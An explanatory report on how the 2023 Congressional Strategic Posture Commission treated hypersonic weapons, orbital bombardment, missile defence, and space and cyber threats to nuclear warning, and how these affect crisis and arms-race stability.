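# The 2023 Strategic Posture Commission on emerging technologies and strategic stability

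## The commission and what it meant by strategic stability

Congress created the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a twelve-member bipartisan panel, to review how the country should deter Russia and China between 2027 and 2035. A country's strategic posture is the forces, plans, infrastructure and industry it has for defending itself and its allies. The commission published its report, *America's Strategic Posture*, in October 2023. Most of the report covers nuclear weapons, along with the submarines, bombers and missiles that carry them and the factories that make them. A smaller part covers hypersonic weapons, conventional long-range missiles, satellites, cyber operations and artificial intelligence, and their effects on nuclear deterrence.

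Deterrence means dissuading an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from the response would outweigh anything the attack could gain. Besides warheads, it requires a government to believe that its weapons would survive an attack, that it would learn of the attack, and that its orders would reach the people who fire the weapons. Non-nuclear technologies can weaken or strengthen any of those beliefs, so a review of nuclear posture has to address them.

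### Mandate, members and method

Congress set up the commission in section 1687 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, the annual law that sets US defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2025), the section called for a threat assessment, a detailed review of nuclear policy and forces, and recommendations on the long-term posture. Legislators also asked how far capabilities other than nuclear weapons can "contribute to or detract from strategic stability". That question frames the commission's discussion of newer technologies and allows for different answers about different weapons.

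Each party chose six of the twelve commissioners. The leaders of the two armed services committees, Democrats Adam Smith and Jack Reed and Republicans Mike Rogers and Jim Inhofe, announced their choices together in March 2022, in the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Selections for Commission on the Strategic Posture*. Madelyn Creedon, a former deputy head of the agency that builds and maintains US nuclear warheads, chaired the commission, and Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, was vice chair. The other members held such different views that they would not usually sign the same document. Rose Gottemoeller had negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and Marshall Billingslea had been the first Trump administration's envoy for arms control.

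The panel met from July 2022 to August 2023 and heard more than 128 briefings, beginning with a long series from the intelligence agencies. It put its detailed threat assessment in a classified annex. The public text has 131 findings and 81 recommendations, and all twelve members agreed to every one.

The commission's unanimity carries some weight given who its members were, but it required compromise. In the preface, which they submitted to the Senate as part of their testimony, *Findings of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture*, the commission's leaders, Creedon and Kyl (2023), write that some commissioners might have put things differently. A number of them thought the US stockpile would inevitably have to grow, but the agreed text calls only for adjustments to the "size and/or composition" of the nuclear force. The commission mostly recommended capabilities rather than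 particular weapons. It also did no cost analysis, and Creedon and Kyl acknowledge only that the recommendations "will cost money". The commissioners could therefore ask for more long-range missiles, tougher satellites, better missile defences and a modified nuclear force without ranking them. When they presented the work to Congress, some members asked how to choose between the nuclear and the conventional items. The classified annex raises a different difficulty, because the briefings underpin the commission's sense of urgency and outside readers have to take much of them on trust.

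In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required annual briefings on how the government is carrying out the commission's recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final text that House and Senate negotiators agreed for the next year's act proposed withholding some Defense Department money until the first briefing took place, which suggests that it was still outstanding in December 2025.

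### Two nuclear peers

The commission's main claim is that the United States will soon face two nuclear peers instead of one. Russia already has an arsenal of comparable size, and the commissioners expect China to become a peer between 2027 and 2035. They rate the risk of a major nuclear war as low, but they think the risk of military conflict with one or both countries has grown, and with it the risk of nuclear use.

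How close China will come to parity depends on what is counted. In 2022 the Defense Department projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace. That is close to the 1,550 deployed long-range warheads that New START allowed each side, but well under half of the total American stockpile of roughly 3,700. The executive summary is also slightly inconsistent about parity. It forecasts two foreign arsenals "on par with our own", but its recommendations for US forces call for planners to address "the possibility" that China will field missiles able to threaten those forces as Russia's do today. The weaker wording seems a safer basis for analysis.

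The commissioners want the United States and its allies to be able to defeat Russian aggression in Europe and Chinese aggression in Asia at the same time with conventional forces. Otherwise, they argue, Washington would have to rely more on nuclear weapons in whichever theatre it had left thinly defended. On this view, a good conventional missile or a satellite network that keeps working under attack contributes to stability even if it has no nuclear role, because it spares a president from having to threaten nuclear use early. Whether it contributes to stability on balance depends on how the other side interprets it, and on this point the definition of stability matters.

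### Broad and narrow stability

*America's Strategic Posture* defines strategic stability broadly on its first page, as roughly a situation in which rivals see neither a pressing need to use force nor a good chance of gaining by it. This includes force of any kind, so an invasion with tanks and landing craft would break stability even if no nuclear weapons were moved or used.

Academic writers usually define strategic stability more narrowly than the commission did. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, reviews the competing usages in "Reclaiming Strategic Stability" (2013), beginning with crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears losing its forces if it waits. Arms-race stability holds when neither side feels driven to build more or better weapons to keep its deterrent. Acton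 notes that others stretch the term to cover the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even generally peaceful relations. The commission's definition is closer to these broader uses.

Both narrow ideas depend on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Leaders who trust their second strike can wait out an alarm. That trust requires warheads that survive and working nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Leaders who doubt either may turn to launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. This saves the missiles from destruction, but it leaves only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

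Suppose a state has 100 warheads and its leaders expect 80 of them to survive an attack. A rival then fields a new weapon, and the leaders now expect only 10 to survive. Nothing else has changed, and the rival may not intend to attack.

Now suppose an alarm comes in, and the leaders must either fire at once or wait to see whether it is real. Say that firing brings on a nuclear war that costs them 80 units of harm, whether or not the alarm was genuine. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false. If it is real, waiting costs 85 units when 80 warheads survive, because the state can still hit back hard and has something left to bargain with. It costs 160 units when only 10 survive, because the state then lies more or less at its enemy's mercy. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, firing looks better than waiting once

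*p* × (harm from waiting and being hit) > (harm from firing).

With 80 survivors, the threshold is 80/85, so the leaders would need to be about 94 per cent sure the alarm was real before they fired. With 10 survivors, it is 80/160, or 50 per cent. If they thought an alarm was 70 per cent likely to be real, they would wait with 80 survivors but launch with 10, and three in ten such launches would start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

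The danger grows when the rival makes the same calculation. Its leaders know that the other state has become quicker to fire, which gives them a reason to fire earlier themselves, and each side's nervousness increases the other's. Thomas Schelling analyzed this spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calling it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The same numbers can also lead to an arms race. If only one warhead in ten now survives an attack, the state would need 800 to be confident of keeping 80. It could instead spend its money on hiding the warheads it has, in submarines or on trucks. This is generally more stabilizing because it restores the state's second-strike capability without increasing the threat to its rival.

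The example's weak point is its assumption that having 10 surviving warheads is much worse than having 80. Ten warheads can destroy ten cities, and for decades China kept a small force on the reasoning that a handful getting through would deter anyone. Leaders who think this way will feel much less pressure than the example implies. But they would still worry if the new weapon were combined with missile defences that might stop most of the ten, or with a way to cut communications with the surviving forces. Much of the dispute over particular technologies depends on how many surviving warheads a government thinks are enough, which outsiders rarely know.

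A crisis can also go wrong when nobody is aiming at nuclear forces. Nuclear and conventional forces may share satellites, sensors, missiles or command links, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. This is called entanglement. A general who blinds a satellite to win a conventional battle may also blind the other side's nuclear warning system. That side's leaders then expect fewer of their nuclear forces to survive a strike, and they cannot tell whether this was the purpose. In the terms of the example, their estimate of *p* rises while their threshold for firing falls.

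### What the broad definition lets through

Suppose the new weapon in the example belongs to the United States and is also very good at stopping an invasion of an ally. It removes the rival's good chance of gaining by force, so a planner using the commission's definition can fairly call it stabilising. But it also removes most of the rival's second-strike capability, so an analyst concerned with crisis stability would also be right to call it dangerous.

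The definition can include the rival's fears, since a government that expects to lose its deterrent if it waits has a pressing need to act, and the commissioners want no such need to exist. But they offer no way to decide cases where a weapon reduces the rival's opportunity while increasing its need, and they focus mostly on opportunity. The executive summary names three changes for "the most effective strategy for stability": an integrated strategy across the whole government, the ability to defeat Russia and China at once with conventional forces, and a nuclear force sized for both. Each concerns what the United States can do to its adversaries or prevent them from doing. The commissioners mention misperception and miscalculation under risk reduction, where they recommend measures to increase predictability when formal treaties are out of reach.

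When American forces are at risk, the commissioners reason just as the narrow school does. They want the United States to keep avoiding reliance on "launch under attack" for its land-based missiles, the American term for much the same thing as launch on warning. They also ask for changes to the force so that China's growing missile forces do not push the United States into such reliance. Their concern is the one in the worked example, with the United States as the vulnerable side. The same list asks for forces that can cover more Chinese targets and penetrate improved Chinese and Russian air and missile defences. Officials in Beijing could see those forces as the weapon in the example that takes them from 80 to 10, though the commission would answer that China's own build-up came first.

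There is still a decent case for the broad definition. Crisis stability and arms-race stability are compatible with a great deal of conventional violence. Strategists have worried since the 1960s that two states with perfectly secure second strikes might feel freer to fight below the nuclear level, since neither expects the other to use nuclear weapons. The commission's main fear was an attack on an American ally, so it could hardly adopt a definition of stability that didn't cover such an attack. But "stabilising", used this way, can mean little more than "good for American deterrence". It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether each technology makes aggression less tempting and whether it makes any nuclear power quicker to fire its weapons or build more.

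### Where the technologies appear

The commissioners discussed the newer technologies under several headings. Space, cyber and conventional strike each have their own heading in the chapter "Non-Nuclear Capabilities". Artificial intelligence and quantum computing come under "emerging technologies", where the commissioners advise the United States and its allies to stay at the cutting edge, in part to avoid strategic surprise, in which a rival suddenly gains a capability that the United States cannot match or counter.

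The executive summary gives some idea of how much weight each technology received. It recommends fielding more long-range non-nuclear missiles, sooner than current plans provide, and adopting a space strategy with both offensive and defensive elements. Cyber has a heading in the body of the report but no recommendation in the summary. Hypersonic weapons have no heading. Several chapters mention them, both among the threats from Russia and China and under missile defence, but the executive summary mentions them only once, as weapons to intercept. Readers have to piece together the commission's view of how they affect stability from passages written for other purposes.

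## Hypersonic weapons, orbital bombardment and conventional long-range strike

Hypersonic weapons are new because of the paths they take to the target, not their speed. The warhead of an ordinary intercontinental missile comes down at more than twenty times the speed of sound, and the United States has faced such warheads since about 1960. A weapon's path determines when a defender detects it and how well the defender can predict where it will land.

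### Paths and warning

A ballistic missile burns its fuel for a few minutes and then coasts. Gravity largely determines its path from there, so once a defender has measured its speed and direction at burnout, computers can calculate the point of impact with most of the flight still to come. A hypersonic glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but it then re-enters the thin upper atmosphere and glides, steering as it goes. A defender can tell its general direction from the launch, but the target may lie hundreds of kilometres to either side.

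A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) puts a weapon into low orbit and fires a braking rocket to bring it down before it completes a circuit. Until the rocket fires, any place under the weapon's track could be the target. The weapon can also take the longer route around the planet and arrive from the south. A multiple orbital system (MOBS) circles more than once, so its owner can choose when to bring it down.

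Height matters because radars on the ground cannot see past the horizon. Geometry gives rough figures for a radar standing next to the target:

| Weapon | Typical height | Distance at which the radar first sees it | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1,200 km at its peak | 3,500 km | about 10 minutes |
| Weapon in low orbit | 150 km | 1,400 km | about 3 minutes |
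| Glide vehicle at ten times the speed of sound | 50 km | 800 km | about 4 minutes |

Radars closer to the attacker give more warning time. The Strategist's *Can US missile-defence systems handle China's new missiles?* explains that US radars in Alaska, California, Greenland and Britain track missiles for the interceptors. Most of these radars cover the northern approaches, and the article describes an orbital weapon as going through the "back door".

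### The 2021 test and the "unwarned" strike

On 27 July 2021 China launched a glide vehicle on an orbital path. The commissioners say it travelled 40,000 km, about the circumference of the Earth. The Pentagon later judged that the test "likely demonstrated" China's ability to field such a weapon, according to TWZ's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. John Hyten, the retired Air Force general who described the vehicle as flying "around the world", later served on the commission.

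The commissioners' argument that a weapon of this kind could allow China to strike American leaders without warning is too strong if taken literally. A rocket that can reach orbit burns hot, and US infrared satellites are used to detect that heat. University of Leicester researchers pointed out in SpaceWar's *Leicester researchers analyse consequences of China space weapon test* (2021) that the United States can spot FOBS launches partly with these satellites. The southern route is also slow. A weapon in low orbit needs more than an hour to travel the roughly 29,000 km from Beijing to Washington that way, while a ballistic missile covers the Arctic route of about 11,000 km in half an hour.

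The commission has a stronger argument about what happens after the launch. Patty-Jane Geller, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in Defense News' *Chinese hypersonic missile test unlikely to trigger arms race, experts say* that the United States can detect most large launches but might not be able to track a glide vehicle throughout its flight. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also raised the concern that observers could not tell whether an orbiting object carried a nuclear weapon. China launches dozens of satellites a year, and its foreign ministry described the reported 2021 flight as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. An American officer might therefore see the launch, log it as a satellite, and learn otherwise only three minutes before impact, so "unrecognised" would describe such an attack more accurately than "unwarned".

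This gap is closing somewhat. In February 2024 the United States launched two experimental satellites designed to track gliders by their heat after the rocket has burned out. Killing the president would also probably do an attacker little good, because command would pass to a successor and American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. China may well have wanted only to get around the interceptors in Alaska. Even so, leaders who believe they could be killed without warning have reason to delegate launch authority or act on a doubtful alarm, so the weapon is bad for crisis stability whatever its owner intends.

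### A ban on orbital weapons

The commissioners propose a global ban on testing and deploying FOBS and MOBS, for which there is good precedent. The Soviet Union deployed a nuclear FOBS from 1969 to 1983. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but American officials held at the time that a weapon that came down before completing an orbit did not violate it. Negotiators closed that gap in the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 and again in START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, which forbade systems for placing nuclear weapons into even "a fraction of an Earth orbit". START I expired in 2009, and New START did not include the clause. China was not a party to any of these bilateral treaties.

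A ban on testing would be fairly easy to verify, since any country with infrared satellites can detect the launch and no military would rely heavily on a weapon it had never tested. A ban on deployment would be harder to verify because the same rocket could carry a satellite. The drafters would also need to distinguish gliders from spaceplanes, because the United States and China both fly spaceplanes that return from orbit.

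The larger obstacle is that China would be giving up a way around American missile defences, and Washington has offered nothing in exchange. There has been little visible progress since 2023. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. The resolution was prompted by concerns about a Russian anti-satellite weapon, and it would not have covered a missile that completes less than one orbit.

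### Griffin's case for American hypersonic weapons

For the argument that the United States needs conventional hypersonic missiles of its own, the commissioners turned to Michael Griffin, who ran the Pentagon's research and engineering from 2018 to 2020. They took his words from the 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021). His reasoning goes like this:

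1. China can use hypersonic missiles to hit American aircraft carriers and forward bases.
2. The United States has no way to answer in kind.
3. A president facing such an attack would therefore have to let China have its way or use nuclear weapons.

China's ability to hit the carriers and bases is the best supported of these claims. The former leaders of the US Air Force and Army who chaired an Atlantic Council task force write of adversaries fielding "hundreds of hypersonic weapons". But China's older ballistic missiles threaten the same bases, so much of the danger predates the gliders. Defences also offer some protection. In May 2023 a Patriot battery in Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia calls hypersonic.

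Griffin's claim that the United States could not answer in kind was true when he made it, if "in kind" means with another hypersonic missile. But a president should care about whether American forces can destroy the necessary targets. Amy Woolf, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the options for striking quickly at long range in *Conventional Warheads for Ballistic Missiles* (Woolf 2006). She wrote that aircraft and ship-launched cruise missiles could also do this, but that only long-range ballistic missiles could strike suddenly at the start of an unexpected conflict. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes nearly two hours to fly 1,600 km, so it can reach an airfield or a fuel depot, but a truck-mounted missile launcher may have moved before it arrives.

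Speed is therefore useful against a limited set of targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018) called prompt strike a "niche" capability that would supplement other conventional weapons and not replace nuclear ones. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a hypersonic missile like the Army's would cost about $41 million, roughly twenty times the price of a Tomahawk, and that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads could do much of the same work for less.

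If the United States does not have to answer in kind, a president has choices besides surrender and nuclear war, such as ordering submarines to sink Chinese ships, sending bombers with cruise missiles, or blockading oil shipments. Griffin's defenders can fairly reply that China's first salvo might destroy the ships and airfields from which the slower weapons are launched, which is a reason to have many long-range missiles on launchers that survive. The commissioners' recommendation to field more long-range non-nuclear missiles sooner fits this reasoning better than it fits Griffin's quotation, which would justify buying a few very fast missiles.

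The Army has repeatedly delayed Dark Eagle, its truck-launched hypersonic glide vehicle with a conventional warhead. A month before the commission reported, Judson (2023), in *US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year's end*, quoted the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, as saying "We're finding problems". By February 2025 the Army expected to field the weapon by the end of that September, according to Judson (2025), in *Army will field its long-range hypersonic weapon by end of fiscal year*. It missed that date as well. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the first battery was "fully fielded", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* gives the range as more than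 1,700 miles, or about 2,700 km. At that range a battery on Guam could not reach the Chinese mainland, so the Army would need a host such as Japan or the Philippines. A single battery gives a president little of the option that Griffin had in mind.

### Targets on Chinese and Russian soil

The commissioners also want conventional missiles that can reach sensors and data centres inside China and Russia. The military reasoning is sound, because a Chinese missile can hit a moving carrier only if radars and satellites find the ship and computers pass its position to the launcher. Disabling part of that system may be cheaper than shooting down every missile.

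In their account of the Chinese threat, the commissioners warn that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command system. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. American officials have long suspected that the promise has exceptions. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces provides some evidence for this, as it discusses relaxing the policy if an enemy threatens conventional strikes on nuclear facilities. Chinese diplomats deny that any exception exists.

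The two passages conflict wherever a data centre or radar serves both nuclear and conventional forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, and outsiders do not know how far its crews share communications with purely nuclear units. If the United States struck a command post because it directs attacks on carriers, and the post also served nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would lose contact with part of their nuclear command while more missiles might be on the way. Because of this entanglement, the commission's recommendation could provoke the response that its threat assessment describes.

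Advocates of strikes on mainland China would argue that no government starts a nuclear war over a radar station, and that ruling out such strikes would give China a safe place to fire from. Both arguments have merit, but the first weakens as the strikes continue, because Chinese leaders would be judging the trend as well as the latest hit. A sensible compromise would keep the missiles but put known nuclear sites off limits and require the president's approval to strike sites that might be nuclear. The commissioners do not set out such rules, which would also weaken deterrence if they left large gaps in the target list.

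Short timelines make the judgement harder. Gormley, who studied American plans for strikes within an hour, concluded that such timelines leave leaders "virtually no time" to weigh unintended consequences. While waiting for a slower missile, a president may learn what else is in the target building.

### Telling a conventional missile from a nuclear one

Radar cannot distinguish a conventional warhead from a nuclear one. When the George W. Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles in 2006, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack and respond with its nuclear forces. Congress refused most of the funding, largely because of this risk.

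Supporters of the newer weapons reply that none of the American hypersonic missiles now in development carries a nuclear warhead. The Army fires its version from trucks, and the Navy plans to put the same glider on destroyers and attack submarines, well away from the submarines that carry Trident. Supporters also argue that gliders fly lower and flatter than nuclear ballistic missiles, so a good radar could tell them apart, and that Washington could announce launches in advance or let inspectors look at the missiles. They add that a handful of incoming weapons does not resemble a first strike, and that the United States has used cruise missiles and bombers of types that once carried nuclear weapons in many wars without anyone mistaking them for a nuclear attack.

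These replies deal fairly well with confusion about the warhead. In *Silver Bullet?* (2013), Acton distinguishes this from uncertainty about which country a manoeuvring missile is heading for and about whether the attacker is aiming at nuclear or conventional forces. Separate launchers do not help with either. A Chinese officer could be certain that an approaching glider was conventional and still fear that it was about to destroy a nuclear command post. China has also been building large radars and launching infrared satellites, which weakens the earlier argument that it could not misread an attack because it could not see one coming.

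### Judging the two sides' gliders

The commissioners call China's orbital glider "highly destabilizing". A speaker at a U.S. House hearing in the 118th Congress (2023–24) used the same words about new Chinese and Russian weapons as a group. Yet the commissioners list hypersonic vehicles among the technologies that could help US nuclear forces. The usual American defence of US gliders, that they are conventional, does not apply here because these would be nuclear weapons.

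Purpose could justify the difference if the United States wanted gliders only to get retaliatory warheads through improved Russian and Chinese defences. The gliders would then strengthen its second strike without helping it to strike first. But China can make the same argument for its orbital weapon, and its case is stronger because it has fewer warheads and faces more capable defences. The other side also cannot see a weapon's purpose, only its capabilities.

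A distinction based on the weapons' design is easier to defend. An orbital weapon can approach from any direction and conceal its target until the last minutes, whereas a glider on a land-based missile in Wyoming starts from a known place and sets off in a known direction. The commissioners could therefore object to the orbital path but not to gliding, and the ban they propose does make that distinction. They would still have to say what they think of a nuclear glider on a submarine close to the Chinese coast, which would give Beijing little more warning than an orbital weapon would give Washington.

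### Defences against small attacks

The commissioners want missile defences, including some against hypersonic weapons, that can stop limited "coercive" strikes by Russia or China. An enemy losing a regional war might fire a few missiles at American ports or air bases to frighten Washington into stopping. A president without defences would have to accept the damage or escalate. Defences would force the enemy either to give up the idea or to fire so many missiles that the attack is no longer limited and invites full retaliation.

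The US missile defence can blunt a small attack while leaving Russia's deterrent more or less intact. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. If each has a 60 per cent chance of a hit, close to the system's record in tests, and failures are independent, four interceptors aimed at one warhead will all miss only 2.6 per cent of the time. The defence then has an 88 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in a five-warhead attack. If the enemy sends a hundred warheads, more than seventy get through on average.

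The problem arises with smaller nuclear forces. In the previous section's example, a state had 100 warheads and expected only ten to survive a first strike. The same 44 interceptors would have about a three-in-four chance of stopping all ten. For ten to get through on average, about 33 would have to survive the first strike. With one in ten surviving, the state would need around 330 warheads instead of 100. It might also build weapons that avoid the interceptors, such as gliders that fly in the upper atmosphere, because the interceptors can only hit targets in space. In March 2018, Putin presented Russia's new nuclear weapons, including the Avangard glide vehicle, as a response to American missile defence.

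China's motives are less clear. The Daily Signal's article argues that the United States had made no advance in offensive nuclear weapons that could have provoked China's build-up, and attributes the build-up to Xi Jinping's ambition for a first-rank military. That ambition probably explains much of it, but Chinese officials complain chiefly about American defences and precise conventional missiles, and the absence of new US nuclear weapons does not address those complaints.

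President Trump has since gone well beyond the commission's recommendations. His executive order of 27 January 2025 began the programme now called Golden Dome, which is meant to defend the country against any foreign aerial attack, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 he put the cost at about $175 billion and promised a working system in about three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space-based interceptors able to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. China and Russia condemned the project as destabilising in a joint statement the same month. Even if the commissioners asked only for protection against small attacks, Chinese planners have to prepare for what the system might become, because the United States no longer promises to keep it small.

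New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing before the treaty lapsed. It had already lost much of its value, because inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. While the treaty was working, Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors and counted the missiles that carry it under the limits. Supporters of conventional gliders propose roughly the same measures to prevent confusion over whether a glider's warhead is nuclear or conventional. Both countries can now legally load spare warheads onto missiles they already have, and growing American missile defences give Russia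 one more reason to do so.

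## Space and cyber threats to nuclear warning and command

When New START ended in February 2026, so did a promise by Russia and the United States not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. The promise left out many military satellites and never bound China. Interference with satellites is one of the likelier ways for a conventional war to become nuclear. The commissioners worry about cyberattacks for much the same reason.

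### How blinding a satellite could lead to a launch

American early-warning satellites orbit about 36,000 km up and detect the heat of missile launches. The United States designed them to warn of a nuclear attack, but it also uses them in conventional wars. In January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of incoming Iranian missiles. A country firing conventional missiles at American bases would therefore have a sound military reason to blind the satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes on satellites "incidental attacks" because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect.

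Acton thinks the risk is growing because militaries have better weapons for these attacks and increasingly plan to make them, while nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment. The United States also cut its spare capacity after the Cold War to save money. Conventional gliders would add to the risk because Russian early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. That would give Washington a reason to attack satellites that may previously have played no part in conventional fighting.

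A country whose satellites are disabled in an attack doesn't know the attacker's motive, which could be to blind it before a nuclear first strike. The commissioners recall that governments once took attacks on early warning and nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems as a sign of nuclear attack, which was a fair inference when there were few other reasons to attack them. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war, and the agreement is still in force.

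Some invented numbers show how the danger builds. Suppose leaders fighting a conventional war put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 per cent. They think an enemy about to launch one would blind their satellites 90 per cent of the time, and an enemy with only conventional aims 30 per cent of the time. When the satellites fail, the chance of a nuclear attack rises to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3 per cent.

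Few leaders would start a nuclear war over a 3 per cent chance that they were under attack. A radar report of incoming missiles would raise that chance to about 74 per cent if the radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. In the example from the first section, leaders who expected 80 warheads to survive would still wait, while leaders who expected only 10 would fire. If equally reliable satellites had been working and had seen no launch, the chance after the radar alarm would have been below 5 per cent, and both would have waited. Most of the harm from losing the satellites comes from being unable to check the next alarm.

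### Would leaders really fire?

Matthew Kroenig, who later sat on the commission, thinks this danger is exaggerated. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. Leaders who fear for their nuclear forces can send submarines to sea, move missiles into tunnels, hit back with conventional weapons, negotiate or surrender. Firing nuclear weapons at a country with a secure second strike would bring on the destruction they were trying to avoid. Kroenig and Massa add that sharing equipment between nuclear and conventional forces may help stability, because an attacker would have to destroy more targets before it could be confident of a disarming strike.

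They also find no case in which an attack on shared systems led to nuclear use. Events since then partly support that finding. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. A war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, would be a much harder test of the finding.

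The argument works best for leaders who know that no nuclear attack has begun. In the example, the leaders fire because they believe missiles are already on the way, so holding back no longer seems a way to avoid nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa accept that putting forces on alert or delegating launch authority could cause accidents, and say this "may deserve further study". Their reassurance about China also rested partly on its weak early warning, which China has been improving. Deliberate nuclear retaliation for an attack on a satellite does seem unlikely, but it is easier to imagine leaders who have lost half their sensors launching by mistake.

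### Chinese and Russian capabilities

The commissioners say China and Russia have anti-satellite missiles, jammers, lasers that can dazzle or damage a satellite's sensors, and devices that can attack other satellites from orbit. They also warn of cyber attacks on infrastructure. Plenty of public evidence supports these concerns. China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile in 2007, and Russia destroyed a defunct satellite in 2021. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers cut off thousands of customers of the satellite company Viasat, including the Ukrainian military, by disabling their modems. In 2023, American agencies disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered infrastructure networks in the United States, including on Guam.

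Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), an American and two Chinese scholars, judged that the satellites and ground radars used for early warning and communications appeared vulnerable to non-nuclear weapons.

According to the commissioners, the Chinese military groups its cyber, space and nuclear forces in one strategic deterrent. Chinese commanders might therefore see an attack on an American satellite as a warning, well short of nuclear use, while American officers took it as preparation for a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might also regard an American attack on their satellites as an attack on the whole deterrent. Outsiders cannot be sure how Beijing would behave, but the grouping gives American planners reason to expect attacks on satellites and networks early in a war.

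### The alleged Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024, four months after the commission reported, the White House announced that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. American officials later confirmed that the weapon was a nuclear device intended for orbit, and said Russia had not yet deployed it. Putin denied any intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. The American officials pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in 2022 into a little-used orbit about 2,000 km up. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under high radiation, but a State Department official replied that the radiation there was too weak for the tests Russia described. In April 2025, satellite-tracking companies reported that Cosmos 2553 appeared to be tumbling.

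The United States has published little of its evidence, so outsiders can judge the effects of a nuclear anti-satellite weapon more easily than whether Russia is close to having one. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific, and the radiation crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A similar explosion today could disable hundreds or thousands of satellites, including Russian and Chinese ones, so the weapon is a poor choice for a limited war. It might still appeal to a government that had few satellites left to lose, or that wanted to threaten networks with too many satellites to shoot down one by one.

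### Satellite networks that can take losses

The commissioners urge the United States to deploy a more resilient satellite network quickly. Only about half a dozen satellites in high orbit provide most American early warning, so an enemy could severely damage the system by disabling six. If 28 satellites shared the job, losing six would remove about a fifth of them. The enemy would gain less by striking first, and American leaders would still have sensors to check an alarm. The network also poses no direct threat to any country's second-strike capability, although Russia and China may object to the help it gives American missile defences.

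The United States has begun to build such a network. In September 2025 the Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, launched the first 21 satellites of a planned group of 126 for communications and 28 for tracking missiles. Having many satellites protects the network best against weapons that destroy one at a time. A nuclear explosion in low orbit or a flaw in shared software could disable many at once. Service can also fail while the satellites are undamaged, as it did for Viasat's customers.

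Another approach is to carry nuclear and conventional messages on separate satellites. The satellites that carry the president's nuclear orders also carry messages for troops in battle, so an enemy has a reason to attack them in a conventional war. In July 2025 the Space Force awarded Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for new satellites dedicated to nuclear command, while other satellites are to take over the battlefield messages. An enemy would then have less to gain from attacking the nuclear command satellites in a conventional war. But if it attacked them anyway, American leaders would be less likely to believe an innocent explanation.

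### The case for and against offensive weapons

The commissioners also want the American space strategy to include offensive weapons, and the Space Force has moved openly in that direction. In 2020 it put into service an improved ground-based jammer that can block satellite communications. The Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025) sets out a much wider range of attacks for planners to consider, including destroying or disrupting satellites, interfering with their links, and striking launch sites and command facilities on the ground. But Charles Galbreath of the Mitchell Institute, an air and space power think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Doc Spells Out How USSF Will Use Space Control* that some of these things "are not here today".

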